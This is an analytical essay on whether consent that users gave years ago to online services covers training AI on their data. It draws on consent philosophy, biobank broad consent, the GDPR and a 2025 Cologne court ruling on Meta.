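# Consent given when the future value of personal data was unforeseeable

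## How data given for one service came to train AI

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including posts, images, voice recordings and records of behaviour. Since the early days of the commercial internet, people have given it to companies in return for email, photo storage, search and social networks, usually free of charge. Demand for this data to train artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and some developers have paid large sums for it. Most of the people who supplied the data had agreed to some terms, often many years earlier, and users, companies and regulators now dispute whether those terms cover AI training.

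Critics make three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others. The *scope objection* is that users never agreed to AI training. The *fairness objection* is that they did agree, but in a bargain too one-sided to enforce. The *sharing objection* is that, even if the bargain was valid, companies should share the unexpected gain with the people whose data produced it.

### What a user agrees to

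Someone who signs up for an online service normally meets two documents. The terms of service are a standard contract, which the user can accept or refuse but not negotiate. The privacy policy is a notice of what personal data the company collects and what it does with them. Americans call this arrangement "notice and consent". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that it leaves consumers to investigate a company's practices and decide whether to use the service. Few people do, and reading all the policies they meet would take hundreds of hours. King and colleagues had to work through 28 documents to learn what six American chatbot developers do with their users' conversations.

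A click on "I agree" can do any of three things, which people often treat as one. It can grant a contract licence, which permits a company to use the user's content in ways the user could otherwise forbid, within limits set by the contract's wording. Google's *Terms of Service* (2012) are a typical example. Users kept ownership of what they uploaded, but gave Google "and those we work with" a worldwide licence to copy, modify and publish it for "operating, promoting and improving our Services, and to develop new ones". The licence continued after a user left.

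Consent under data protection law differs from acceptance of a contract. In the European Union, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (King and Meinhardt, 2024) describes consent as the strictest, because the person can later withdraw it, and legitimate interest, which rests on the company's own needs, as the loosest. Consent is generally valid only if the person has a genuine choice and can refuse without detriment. When European regulators drafted guidelines in 2019 that separated consent from acceptance of a contract, the advertising trade body IAB Europe (2019) complained that the draft did not explain how two such similar ideas differ. The final guidelines kept the distinction and, according to the National Law Review, treat the two as entirely different concepts. The right to withdraw consent largely resolves the complaint,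 since a party to a contract cannot normally cancel their obligations at will.

A person has morally consented to an act if, given what she understood and was free to refuse, she has given up her complaint against it. A court may enforce a licence that a user never read, but she may still reasonably deny that she agreed to what followed. The *scope* of consent is the set of acts it permits, and the same click can have one scope in contract law, a narrower one in data protection law and another in morals.

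### Three routes into a training set

A company can train models on what its own users have given it. King and colleagues found that all six developers they studied (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear to train on users' chats by default. Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who opted in. Microsoft and Meta also use data from their older services. Microsoft's policy lists data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and users' interactions with advertisements, and Meta's covers posts, photos and captions, though not private messages. The companies mostly leave out business customers' data unless those customers opt in. They can evidently run these services without training on the customer's data, and they do so for customers with more bargaining power.

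A platform can also license or sell its users' data to a developer. The users' only contract is with the platform, so the licence they gave it must cover both the transfer and the training. Reddit, the discussion site, has licensed posts in this way, and Reuters' *Inside Big Tech’s underground race to buy AI training data* (2024) described talks over the 13 billion photos and videos held by Photobucket, the leading image host of the early 2000s.

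Scraping, in which a program copies public web pages in bulk, requires no agreement with anyone. Developers often start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected such copies for years. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and accompanying text drawn from Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. They also estimated that the face-blurring tool supplied by the dataset's curators missed at least 100 million faces. Since 2023, many websites have added instructions for AI crawlers to keep out, but these snapshots had already been taken.

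Hong and colleagues also distinguish the person shown in a picture from the person who uploads it. The person shown may not know about the upload, and it is hard to see how anything the uploader agreed to could count as that person's consent. The problem is worst with scraping, but it also arises when a platform licenses group photographs.

### What training does with the data

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. To make the model perform well on new examples, a training program runs other examples through it, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, repeating this a vast number of times. Each person's data therefore leaves a trace spread across the parameters and mixed with everyone else's, and engineers have no clean way to find and delete it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do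 What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains. The sure method is to train a new model from scratch without the data, which is often prohibitively expensive. Researchers have devised cheaper approximations, but the accuracy of most of them remains poorly understood, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field.

Even perfect removal of a person's data from a model would undo only what that data added. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) starts from a measure of how far a model has memorised an example: the probability that the model gets the example right when it was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. The difference is large for oddities, such as a cat labelled as a chair, and small for ordinary examples, because similar ones teach the model the same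 thing. Removing one person's holiday pictures would still leave the model able to recognise a beach, because it learned from other beach pictures too.

The timing of consent matters more for AI training than for file storage. A user can have a company delete her photographs from its servers, but *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a Texas Law Review note, observes that a deletion request does not change a model that has already trained on them.

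### Who foresaw the value, and when

Some companies knew early that ordinary use of a service could supply training data. In 2007 Google opened GOOG-411, a free telephone directory that callers operated by voice. Garg (2009), in *A question about Google and Google voice*, quotes Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, as saying about eighteen months earlier that the service was about getting many people to talk so that Google could train a speech model on their speech. Mike Cohen, who built Google's speech group, said in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the main reason was to offer local search by phone, though the company logged every call and found the recordings to be "a source of valuable training data". The two disagree about the motive, but both accounts show that Google understood the calls were useful for training. Google engineers Bacchiani, Beaufays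 and colleagues reported that for business names, performance rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data brought roughly the same gain.

People who solved reCAPTCHA tests typed words from scanned books to prove that they were human. Google, which bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, used the answers to digitise the books and later to build datasets for machine learning.

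In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, chief executive of the image-recognition company Clarifai, emailed a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for user photos. The co-founder sent about three million from a personal email account, without a contract or payment, according to ComplexDiscovery. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that the transfer broke OkCupid's privacy policy, and that Clarifai asked OkCupid because OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid settled in March 2026 without a financial penalty. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, then deleted the photos, which it had held for more than eleven years, and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

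All of these uses helped machines recognize speech, text or faces. Models that write text or produce pictures came later. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nobody paid those users or, as far as is known, the sites. Large-scale payment began in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all signed deals with the stock-photo company Shutterstock. By early 2024 enough prices were public to compare. The Reddit figure below comes from press reports of its contract with Google, and the others come from the Reuters investigation.

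| Seller | Material | Price | Status in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files | $25 million to $50 million per large buyer at first | Agreed |
| Freepik | Most of an archive of 200 million images | 2 to 4 cents an image | Agreed with two buyers |
| Reddit | Users' posts | $60 million a year from Google | Agreed |
| Photobucket | 13 billion photos and videos | 5 cents to $1 a photo, over $1 a video | Under discussion |
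| Defined.ai | Content from people who consented | $1 to $2 an image, 0.1 cent a word | Usual rates |

Reddit reported data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years in the filing for its 2024 share sale, according to 404 Media. Defined.ai, a data company that obtains consent and shares its earnings with contributors, quoted rates per image at least 25 times Freepik's. Consent alone cannot explain that gap, because Defined.ai also removes identifying details and the pictures themselves differ. But the rates show that a trade in training data with consenting, paid contributors already existed. Its chief executive, Daniela Braga, told Reuters that she avoided buying from platforms like Photobucket because she considered it "very risky".

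Some firms foresaw certain uses of this data before their users did, but others seem not to have. In 2007, Google clearly knew more than its callers about how useful recorded voices were for training speech models. Clarifai knew in 2014 that dating photos could improve image recognition, and OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, so they stood to gain if it succeeded. Platforms as a group seem to have been much less far-sighted about generative AI. Reddit let outsiders collect its posts in bulk for free until 2023, which suggests that it had not expected to license them for $60 million a year. Photobucket claimed an "unrestricted right" to sell uploads for AI training only in October 2023, after its users had fallen from 70 million to 2 million. Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold* notes that AI-generated pictures were science fiction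 when the site opened in 2003, and nothing suggests that the company foresaw them any better than its customers did.

That is evidence, though not proof, that neither companies nor users foresaw this use of the data. A company can reserve the right to a use without foreseeing it. Google's 2012 licence to "develop new" services could cover products that nobody at Google had yet imagined, and lawyers draft such clauses for that purpose. Users had no comparable way to reserve rights over unforeseen uses. Even when both sides were equally unable to predict future uses, the contract could give the company the right to them.

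### Ana's case

A hypothetical case makes the complaints easier to compare. In 2012 Ana joins a photo site and accepts a licence that lets the site use her pictures "to operate and improve the service". In 2025 the site licenses its archive of pictures from 100 million users to an AI developer for $60 million, or $0.60 a user.

The figures are modest compared with the real market. The total equals one year of Google's payments to Reddit, and at Freepik's rates $0.60 would buy between 15 and 30 images. Ana's licence is narrower than the one Google used in the same year, since it mentions neither new services nor outside partners. The nearest real dispute is *Pierce v. Photobucket*. According to Goldman's *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, the lead plaintiff accepted the site's 2008 terms and last logged in ten years before the company claimed rights over users' biometric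 data.

If Ana presses the scope objection, most of the argument will be about the word "improve". A model that belongs to another company and never runs on the photo site does not obviously improve the site. The site would have a better case if the deal also gave it a tool for sorting its users' pictures. The fairness objection depends on what the site knew in 2012 and whether Ana could have had the service on any other terms. The sharing objection could succeed even if the other two failed, and Ana could make it even if the licence had named AI training in its first line.

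## What consent covers when nobody can foresee the future

The photo site could rely on Ana's 2012 click to license her pictures in 2025 only if her consent was valid and permitted that licensing.

Consent is valid when it releases someone from a duty (Dougherty 2020, *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*). A dentist who pulls a tooth without permission wrongs the patient, but the patient's agreement makes the same act permissible. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, describe this agreement as the patient waiving her right against the dentist. Most writing on consent comes from medical ethics, where valid consent requires capacity, voluntariness and information, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A person has capacity if she can make the decision for herself, which a small child or a heavily sedated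 patient cannot. She consents voluntarily if nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Some users opened their accounts as children and may have lacked the capacity to consent. For an adult like Ana, whom nobody forced to join a photo site, the difficulty is whether she had enough information. Philosophers disagree about how much information valid consent requires.

### How far a yes reaches

Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is about what determines the scope of a person's consent. Woodard gives an example in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. A woman tells a friend that he may stay in her summer home while she is away, and the question is whether he may also bring his partner or his dog.

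One answer is that a visitor may do whatever the owner intended to permit. This gives her a lot of control, but it lets her private thoughts override what she plainly said. Suppose she tells him to bring his dog, believing it is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. Her consent surely covers the Labrador, and Woodard thinks it would even if she had privately wanted no Labradors in the house.

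Millum and Bromwich hold that the two parties' shared understanding determines what consent covers. In one of their cases, a doctor asks Vincent if she may put a needle into his arm, and he agrees. He imagines the thin needle used to draw blood, but she uses a much wider one to take a muscle sample. His consent covers the wide needle if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, even though he pictured a thin one and would have refused had he seen the wide one. It does not cover the wide needle if he took the word to mean only the thin kind.

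The word "improve" in Ana's licence works the same way. If she took it to mean any change that makes the photo site better, she permitted the site to train a photo-sorting tool on her pictures, even if she had never heard of such a tool. If the site privately took it to mean anything that earned money, that meaning does not bind her, because she did not share it.

Dougherty instead holds that an act falls within the scope of consent if the evidence, including any the other party had a duty to look for, supports the interpretation that the consenter meant to permit it. The friend with the dog can consider custom and what he knows of the owner, and he can ask her. The more harm a misunderstanding would do, the more evidence he needs. In 2012 the photo site could not have asked its users about a use it had not imagined. By 2025 it could have emailed them, and a deal over 100 million people's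 pictures seems important enough to require at least that.

Woodard objects that this test is very demanding and that the two sides will often disagree about which evidence counts. Ana and the site would disagree about what "improve" means. But on either account, it is hard to read permission to improve one service as permission to supply another company. A user would have much less room to object under Google's 2012 licence, which covered new services and outside partners.

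Ana probably never read her licence. Dougherty argues that people who tick the box without reading terms of reasonable length take responsibility for their own ignorance. But many terms are unreasonably long, and people are responsible only for what they could have learned by reading them. Nobody could have learned about image generators from a photo site's terms in 2012.

### Unforeseen uses and unforeseen value

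A woman sells a painting by an unknown artist for $100. Thirty years later the artist is famous, and the buyer resells the painting for $1 million. The buyer hung it on a wall and then sold it, both ordinary things for an owner to do. Only the price was unexpected, so the seller cannot say that she never agreed to what he did.

Whether a farmer has consented to drilling for oil that nobody knew was there depends on what he agreed to. If he sells a field and everything beneath it, a buyer who strikes oil has kept to the terms of the sale. If he only lets a neighbour graze sheep there, the neighbour has no permission to drill, even if the well turns out to be dry. The farmer's complaint is about the drilling, and the oil's value only gives him more reason to pursue it.

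A use of personal data can be new even when nobody profits from it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes an actor who records her voice for a text-to-speech system and agrees to its use for audiobook narration. The same system could then produce her voice endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. She agreed to neither, and she would have a complaint even if the company gave the recordings away.

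AI training on photographs is harder to classify because each side can describe it to suit itself. The site can say it copied and analysed pictures as it always had, and only the price changed. Ana can say it helped to build a machine for making pictures, which no photo site did in 2012. Millum and Bromwich discuss this problem with a blood test, which one could describe as "doing something to someone's body" or in terms of the angle and speed of the needle. They think the right description picks out what the person would otherwise have a right to forbid. This explains why the same click can have different scopes in contract law and data protection law. A licence to copy may settle the matter if Ana's right is a right over copying, but it leaves in place any right she also has over the purposes for which others use her data.

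If the use is new, Ana can raise the scope objection, however much the data is worth. If only the value is new, she must rely on the fairness objection or the sharing objection. The fairness objection requires a defect in the bargain, such as the site withholding what it knew or Ana having no real alternative. The sharing objection requires no defect, but it does require a reason why whoever received a gain that neither side expected should not keep all of it. The seller of the painting would struggle to give one, because she received her asking price and the buyer would have borne the loss if the artist had stayed obscure. The photo site also took a risk by storing pictures for free, but Ana, unlike the seller, never set a price.

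### The argument that the consent was never valid

A more sweeping complaint holds that people who joined online services before anyone foresaw the value of their data never validly consented at all. It runs as follows:

1. Valid consent requires understanding everything that bears materially on the decision.
2. The value of the data for AI training would have borne materially on the decision.
3. At the time, nobody understood that value.
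4. So the consent was invalid.

The conclusion is stronger than Ana needs. If her consent was invalid from the start, the site also lacked permission to store and display her pictures in 2012, which is hard to believe. She could reply that her consent was valid for storage and display, which she understood, but not for training, though that reply is the scope objection.

**What a person must understand.** Millum and Bromwich test the opening premise on Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to an experimental injection. His doctor tells him about two risks and warns that there may be others nobody knows of. There are two more, which matter to Miguel and might have changed his mind, so his consent is invalid on the premise as it stands. The same would be true of every experimental treatment and most other agreements, including the sale of the painting, since people never know everything relevant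 about what they agree to.

Millum and Bromwich therefore require much less. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act she is permitting. She does not need to know all the act's consequences.

A defender of the argument might weaken the premise to require only that people understand the relevant facts the other side knows. Ordinary agreements, including Miguel's, would then be valid, but so would Ana's, because if nobody foresaw the data's value for training, the site knew nothing about it that she didn't.

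Dougherty gives the best support for a stronger premise. He thinks that knowing what act one permits is sometimes not enough for valid consent. In his example, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter. Moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could free him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will fall and kill him before they arrive. The two share no language, so the medic gestures that she could move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. He knows what she proposes to do and she has hidden nothing, yet his gesture does not seem to be valid consent, because he knows neither the risk nor the alternative. Dougherty concludes that a person must be in a good enough position to choose, whether or not the person seeking consent could have improved that position.

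This requirement covers only central facts, such as major risks, major benefits and the main alternatives. Dougherty also allows people to accept risks they do not fully understand, as long as they know the risks exist and roughly how large they are. By that standard, a user who thought a photo site might someday make a little more money from her pictures was not badly informed. But a user whose face ended up in a police recognition system was badly informed, because the harm could be far larger than anything she had reason to consider.

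The site received $0.60 for Ana's pictures in the deal. If someone had told her in 2012 that they would one day earn that much, she would probably have signed up anyway. A professional illustrator might well have refused if she had known that a model trained on her pictures would compete with her for work. She would have objected to that use and its effect on her living, and the price the site received would have had little to do with her decision.

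Consent can be valid even when someone didn't know a fact that would have changed their decision. In Millum and Bromwich's example, Miguel would have refused the injection had he known that the lead researcher has a beard, because beards make him extremely anxious. His doctor had no reason to think the beard relevant, and his consent is still valid. It is also hard to know what users would have done with more information. *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?* (Wolmarans and Voorhoeve, 2022) reviews evidence that people give too little weight to what they give up when a service is free, and that they tend to keep the default settings.

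Whether consent is valid can depend on who was ignorant of a risk. Millum and Bromwich change Miguel's case so that his doctor knows of a third risk and doesn't tell him. Miguel understands the same things as before, but his consent is no longer valid, because by withholding a fact that she has reason to think he would care about, the doctor takes control of a decision that belongs to him. Elsewhere Bromwich and Millum (2013) call this kind of control a form of fraud. Dougherty reaches a similar result with the case of a researcher who gives patients radium enemas. In 1900 the researcher has no duty to disclose a danger that nobody has discovered, but if the researcher knows of the danger in 2000 and stays silent, the patient can complain that the silence invalidated his consent.

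The strongest reason for calling the consent invalid can apply only if the company understood the training value, in which case it is false that nobody knew. Google knew in 2007 that calls to its free directory could train speech models, so a caller could argue that it should have said so. She would still have to show that Google had reason to think she would care, and that its silence influenced her choice. Reddit let outsiders collect its posts for free until 2023, so it seems to have been closer to the researcher of 1900.

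Some companies will have had suspicions that they never followed up. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve point out that the usual accounts of informed consent require companies to disclose known risks but not to investigate suspected ones. They think large social networks may also have a duty to their users to investigate. That duty seems reasonable where a company suspects that its service harms people, which is the case they discuss. It is harder to see why a company must investigate what its users' data might later be worth, except perhaps when it is asking for permanent rights over that data.

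In 2012, neither Ana nor the photo site knew about AI training, but that does not quite settle whether her consent covers it, because the site signed its deal in 2025. Suppose the patient of 1900 had agreed to an enema every year, and the researcher learned of the danger in 1910. The researcher could not use the old agreement to justify continuing. Similarly, by the time the photo site signed its deal, it knew about AI training and knew that users like Ana had joined without any idea of it.

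The comparison has limits. Radium threatened the patient's life, whereas most holiday pictures in a training set pose very little risk. A buyer who discovers that his painting is valuable also doesn't have to go back to the seller, because the sale is complete. Millum and Bromwich note that people cannot withdraw some kinds of consent, such as a transfer of property, but can withdraw others until the act is done. Ana's licence has features of both. She still owns her pictures, which suggests a continuing permission that she could withdraw, but the wording of many licences makes the permission permanent. The case for asking her again is stronger the more her licence resembles a permission she can withdraw.

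Invalid consent also does not always mean that the recipient did wrong or must return what was given. If someone mishears a request and gives away her lawn blower when she meant to give away her mower, the recipient does nothing wrong by taking it. Millum and Bromwich say that she still has reason to ask for it back, though whether she is entitled to it may depend on who was at fault and how burdensome returning it would be. Since a developer cannot easily return what a model has learned from a picture, Ana's claim would probably have to be for money.

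Valid consent also doesn't answer the fairness objection. The dating app Grindr gave people access only if they accepted extensive onward sale of their data. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve deny that this was coercion, because people who go without Grindr are no worse off than they have a right to be. But they think the terms were objectionable, because a dominant company could easily have offered better ones. In their view, having valuable enough options matters more than giving fully informed consent. A test strict enough to guarantee understanding would exclude many people, especially those with less education, from services that benefit them. If they are right, Ana could have a grievance about the choice the site gave her even if she had understood every word of her licence.

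### Whether data analysis defeats informed consent

Several writers think that modern data analysis makes informed consent impossible, even when the company is honest. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that companies cannot give proper notice in advance because the new products involve "future and unanticipated uses" of data. Better drafting would not help much, because a short notice leaves out the details that matter and a complete one would confuse even experts.

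They also argue that refusing to share data is now much less effective. Target studied what customers on its baby-shower registry bought, then looked for the same pattern in other customers' records to find out who else was pregnant. Data from the few who had volunteered the information thus exposed others who had not. Similarly, an AI can be trained on other people's beach pictures instead of Ana's. This makes her refusal less effective, but it does not make her agreement invalid. Likewise, it is wrong to cast someone else's vote even though a single vote rarely decides an election.

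Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they object to making it the only safeguard, so that a signature makes almost any practice acceptable. In medical research, patients see a consent form only after experts have judged that the study is worth doing and its risks are reasonable. Barocas and Nissenbaum want a similar judgement about what companies may ask of their users. This would help someone like Ana more than a longer privacy policy would, but someone else would then decide what she may agree to.

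Informed consent requires at least that the person asking for it knows what she is asking for. Froomkin (2018) argues in *Big Data* that neither side can know this, because the purpose of analyzing the data is to find patterns that nobody expects. He concludes that consent should expire after a time, and that people who want to keep control of their data can only refuse to share it.

This is too quick to conclude that an act is unknown because its findings are. Miguel's doctor does not know what the trial will discover either, which is the reason for holding it. If a researcher asks to search medical records for early signs of heart disease, the patient can understand the request without knowing what the signs will turn out to be. Froomkin's argument is stronger when the request leaves the act itself open. He gives the example of researchers who obtain consent to unspecified future studies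 and then link medical records to data from other sources, such as social media. The patient then has little idea even of what kind of thing she has permitted. His proposal that consent should expire suits such cases well, since the further a use lies in the future, the less anyone can learn about it from an old agreement.

Pistilli and Trevelin apply the same worry to generative AI. They argue that people can agree to the use of their data in training but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model may later produce. Consent is also hard to withdraw once a model has learned from the data, and it may limit a person's later choices, for example if a lender refuses them credit based on a model trained on financial histories. They call the result a "consent gap".

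Different problems contribute to the gap in consent. A voice actor who lets a company use her synthetic voice only for audiobooks does not need to foresee every sentence it might speak. If the company uses it for a political endorsement, her consent is still valid, but the company has exceeded it, and she needs a way to enforce the limit. The difficulty of withdrawing consent is more specific to AI. It is a good reason to ask for clearer consent at the start, just as a surgeon takes more care over consent for an amputation than for a minor procedure. But many valid agreements, including mortgages and marriages, also limit later choices.

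Pistilli and Trevelin also complain that the profits from a synthetic voice go to the company and its customers rather than to the people whose recordings made it possible. Better consent would not resolve this sharing objection, because a speaker could understand the product fully, agree to it freely and still receive nothing.

### Broad consent in biobanks

Medical researchers have dealt with unforeseen uses for decades. A biobank stores tissue samples and health records for studies nobody has designed yet, and asking every donor about every study is slow and expensive. Many biobanks therefore rely on *broad consent*. According to *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, a donor agrees once, after learning about the biobank's general aims and how it will be run. Researchers may then use her sample without asking again if the study fits those aims and meets other requirements, such as ethics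 committee approval. The United States has allowed broad consent in federally supported research since 2018.

Froomkin thinks this "makes a mockery of informed consent". Its defenders reply that he and other critics assume only specific consent can be properly informed. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* calls this the "fallacy of specific consent" and observes that people routinely make broad choices, including letting others decide for them. A person who hires a financial adviser makes a real decision about who will choose her investments, even though she doesn't consent to each one. *Ethics and biobanks* adds that donors need only the information relevant to their choice. If a thousand possible studies carry much the same risks and benefits, a general description of them may be enough.

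The defence is persuasive, and it counts against the view that an unforeseen use automatically falls outside earlier consent. But it depends on limits that online services rarely offer. The broad consent that *Ethics and biobanks* defends covers biomedical research and excludes police investigations, paternity cases and immigration control. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains that an ethics committee usually checks each new study against what the donors agreed to. Some writers describe this as consent to a system of governance, in which the donor trusts the people who will decide on later uses. Ana's photo site had no such committee, and the company that wanted to sell the pictures also decided whether its licence allowed the sale.

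Trust of this kind can fail even in medicine. In 2024 and 2025 there was controversy over research connected with insurance and embryo screening that used data from UK Biobank, a large British collection. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that broad consent becomes unstable when later uses depart from the medical purposes donors had in mind. The studies were still research on health data, so the donors' complaint resembles Ana's about the word "improve", in that broad wording had covered more than they thought they were agreeing to.

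*Dynamic consent* is meant to prevent this through continued contact with donors. Through a website or app, donors can see which proposed studies would use their data, change their preferences and refuse particular kinds of research. A variant called meta-consent lets them choose how often they are asked and about what. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* describes these methods as attractive for new collections, particularly where commercial partners or AI development are involved, but warns that they depend on digital access and constant communication. People also grow tired of answering. Most dynamic consent schemes remain small trials, according to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*.

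*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* proposes a compromise that keeps the single broad agreement but regularly tells patients about finished and planned studies, so they can withdraw from one study or all of them. This would suit a photo site better than a separate request for every use. The site already has accounts, email addresses and a settings page, and it signs far fewer licensing deals than a biobank runs studies. It could announce a proposed deal, name the buyer and give users a month to remove their pictures.

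The notice would have to come before training began, because a developer cannot easily undo training. It would still have missed many of Photobucket's users, because most had left by the time the company claimed the right to sell their pictures for AI training. If the company took their silence as agreement, it could use the pictures of the people who knew least about the plan. Treating silence as refusal would remove most of the archive from sale, and may more accurately reflect what people agreed to when they uploaded pictures in 2003 or 2012.

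## New purposes under European data protection law

In the European Union, a photo site may not need its users' consent, so it may never have to decide what their silence means. Many companies that train AI on their users' data rely instead on legitimate interest, another legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but it also governs companies' current use of data they collected earlier, so it would cover a 2025 deal over pictures from 2012.

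### Specific consent and withdrawal

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, says that consent must relate to a specific purpose and that people should in principle be able to accept some purposes and refuse others. A user who accepted terms that let a site "operate and improve the service" did not give specific consent to AI training. The GDPR's preamble allows broader consent for scientific research, so people may consent to whole areas of study, much as biobank donors do.

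A company that wanted to rely on consent would therefore have to ask again. Anyone who agreed could later withdraw, and the company would have to stop using their data, though what it had already done would remain lawful. It is unclear what stopping means for a model already trained on the data. CNIL recommends that a company choose another legal basis if it cannot guarantee withdrawal. That is sensible, since a company should not promise what it cannot deliver, but it gives companies a reason not to ask for consent when training is hard to undo, which is when clear consent is more important.

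### When a new purpose is compatible with the old one

Purpose limitation forbids a company to use data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them. It does not forbid new purposes as such, even ones that nobody had imagined. If a company has neither the person's consent to the new purpose nor a specific law behind it, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to consider:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
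- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

A photo site that trained a tool to sort its users' own pictures would do fairly well on the Article 6(4) test, because the tool serves the people who supplied the pictures and the data stay with the site. A site that passed the archive to another company would do worse on the link between the original and new purposes and on the context in which the pictures were collected. But Article 6(4) does not assign weights to its factors, so that site could argue that strong safeguards make up for a weak link.

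Lawyers disagree about whether a new purpose that is compatible with the original one also needs its own legal basis. It is safer for a company to assume that it does.

### Why legitimate interest makes old consent less important

A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass a three-step test. Its interest must be lawful and real, and can be commercial. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's. In one of CNIL's examples, an organisation collects public comments from forums and blogs to train a system that predicts how much people will like works of art. Its wish to sell the system may be legitimate, and it may need the comments because training requires a lot of data. It must still weigh the effect on the commenters, who can object for reasons relating to their particular situation.

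None of the steps depends directly on what anyone agreed to. Suppose Ana's 2012 click covered only the storage and display of her pictures. A site relying on consent would have no basis for training on them, but a site relying on legitimate interest could concede that she never agreed to training, because its permission comes from the law rather than from her. Her objection that training exceeds what she agreed to would then lose most of its legal force, even if it is true.

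Her agreement still matters indirectly, because the balancing considers what people could reasonably expect. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can be a suitable basis for training AI. To judge people's expectations, the Board looks at whether the data were public, how the person and the company are related, where the data came from, what privacy settings the service offered and whether the person supplied the data directly. Mentioning AI in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean that people can expect the training. The Board also suggested safeguards that go beyond what the law requires, such as letting people object in advance without giving a reason.

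Expecting a use is a much weaker requirement than agreeing to it. Someone who posts on a public forum can expect strangers to copy her words even if she has not given them permission. A company can also create an expectation, but not consent, by announcing its plans. Yet even this weaker requirement is hard to meet for data from 2012.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered old data of this kind in a ruling of 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced on 10 June 2024 that it would train AI on European users' data from 26 June. It postponed the plan after objections from regulators, including the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU. The Irish regulator then asked the Board for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024.

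In April 2025 Meta announced a new start date, 27 May, for training its AI on users' data. It would use adults' public posts, comments and photos since each account was created, as well as their interactions with its AI. Users could keep their posts out by making them private or by filing an objection, which required no special reason. On 12 May the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, applied for an injunction. The application covered only what users had posted, not their interactions with the AI.

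The court accepted Meta's interest in building a conversational assistant adapted to regional customs, and accepted that Meta needed the posts. The association had proposed using anonymised or synthetic data, or only the interactions with the AI. The court agreed with Meta that these would produce an inferior product, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

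When weighing the interests, the court considered how training would affect users and what they could have expected. It thought the likely harm was small because the posts were already public and search engines could find them, and because Meta removed some identifying details before training. But the court recognised that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, and that Meta could only partly delete data from a trained model. Meta told the court that it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

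The court assessed users' expectations according to when they had posted. Users had to expect AI training on anything they posted from 26 June 2024, because Meta had made its intention clear, even though it later postponed the plan. The court could not find that users expected this for earlier posts. Meta had not properly argued that they did, and for a long time large parts of the public knew neither the term "artificial intelligence" nor that such systems need training on vast amounts of data. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people might have expected outsiders to scrape public web pages, but that did not show that they expected the same of posts in their social media accounts, which social networks often protect against scraping.

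The court added that this kind of training went far beyond the general product improvements that users might have expected. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, also saw a fundamental difference between AI that improves an existing service and a separate model that anyone can use. Ana's complaint about the word "improve" relies on the same distinction.

Even so, the court held that Meta could use the older posts. The users who wrote them could object or make the posts private, which the court considered an effective and reasonable form of protection, and they had about six weeks to do so. The court also gave Meta's interest great weight, partly because the EU's AI Act of 2024 states the aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. A ban would have harmed the core of that interest. The court relied on the opt-out for older posts, whereas users' expectations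 were almost enough to decide the case for newer ones.

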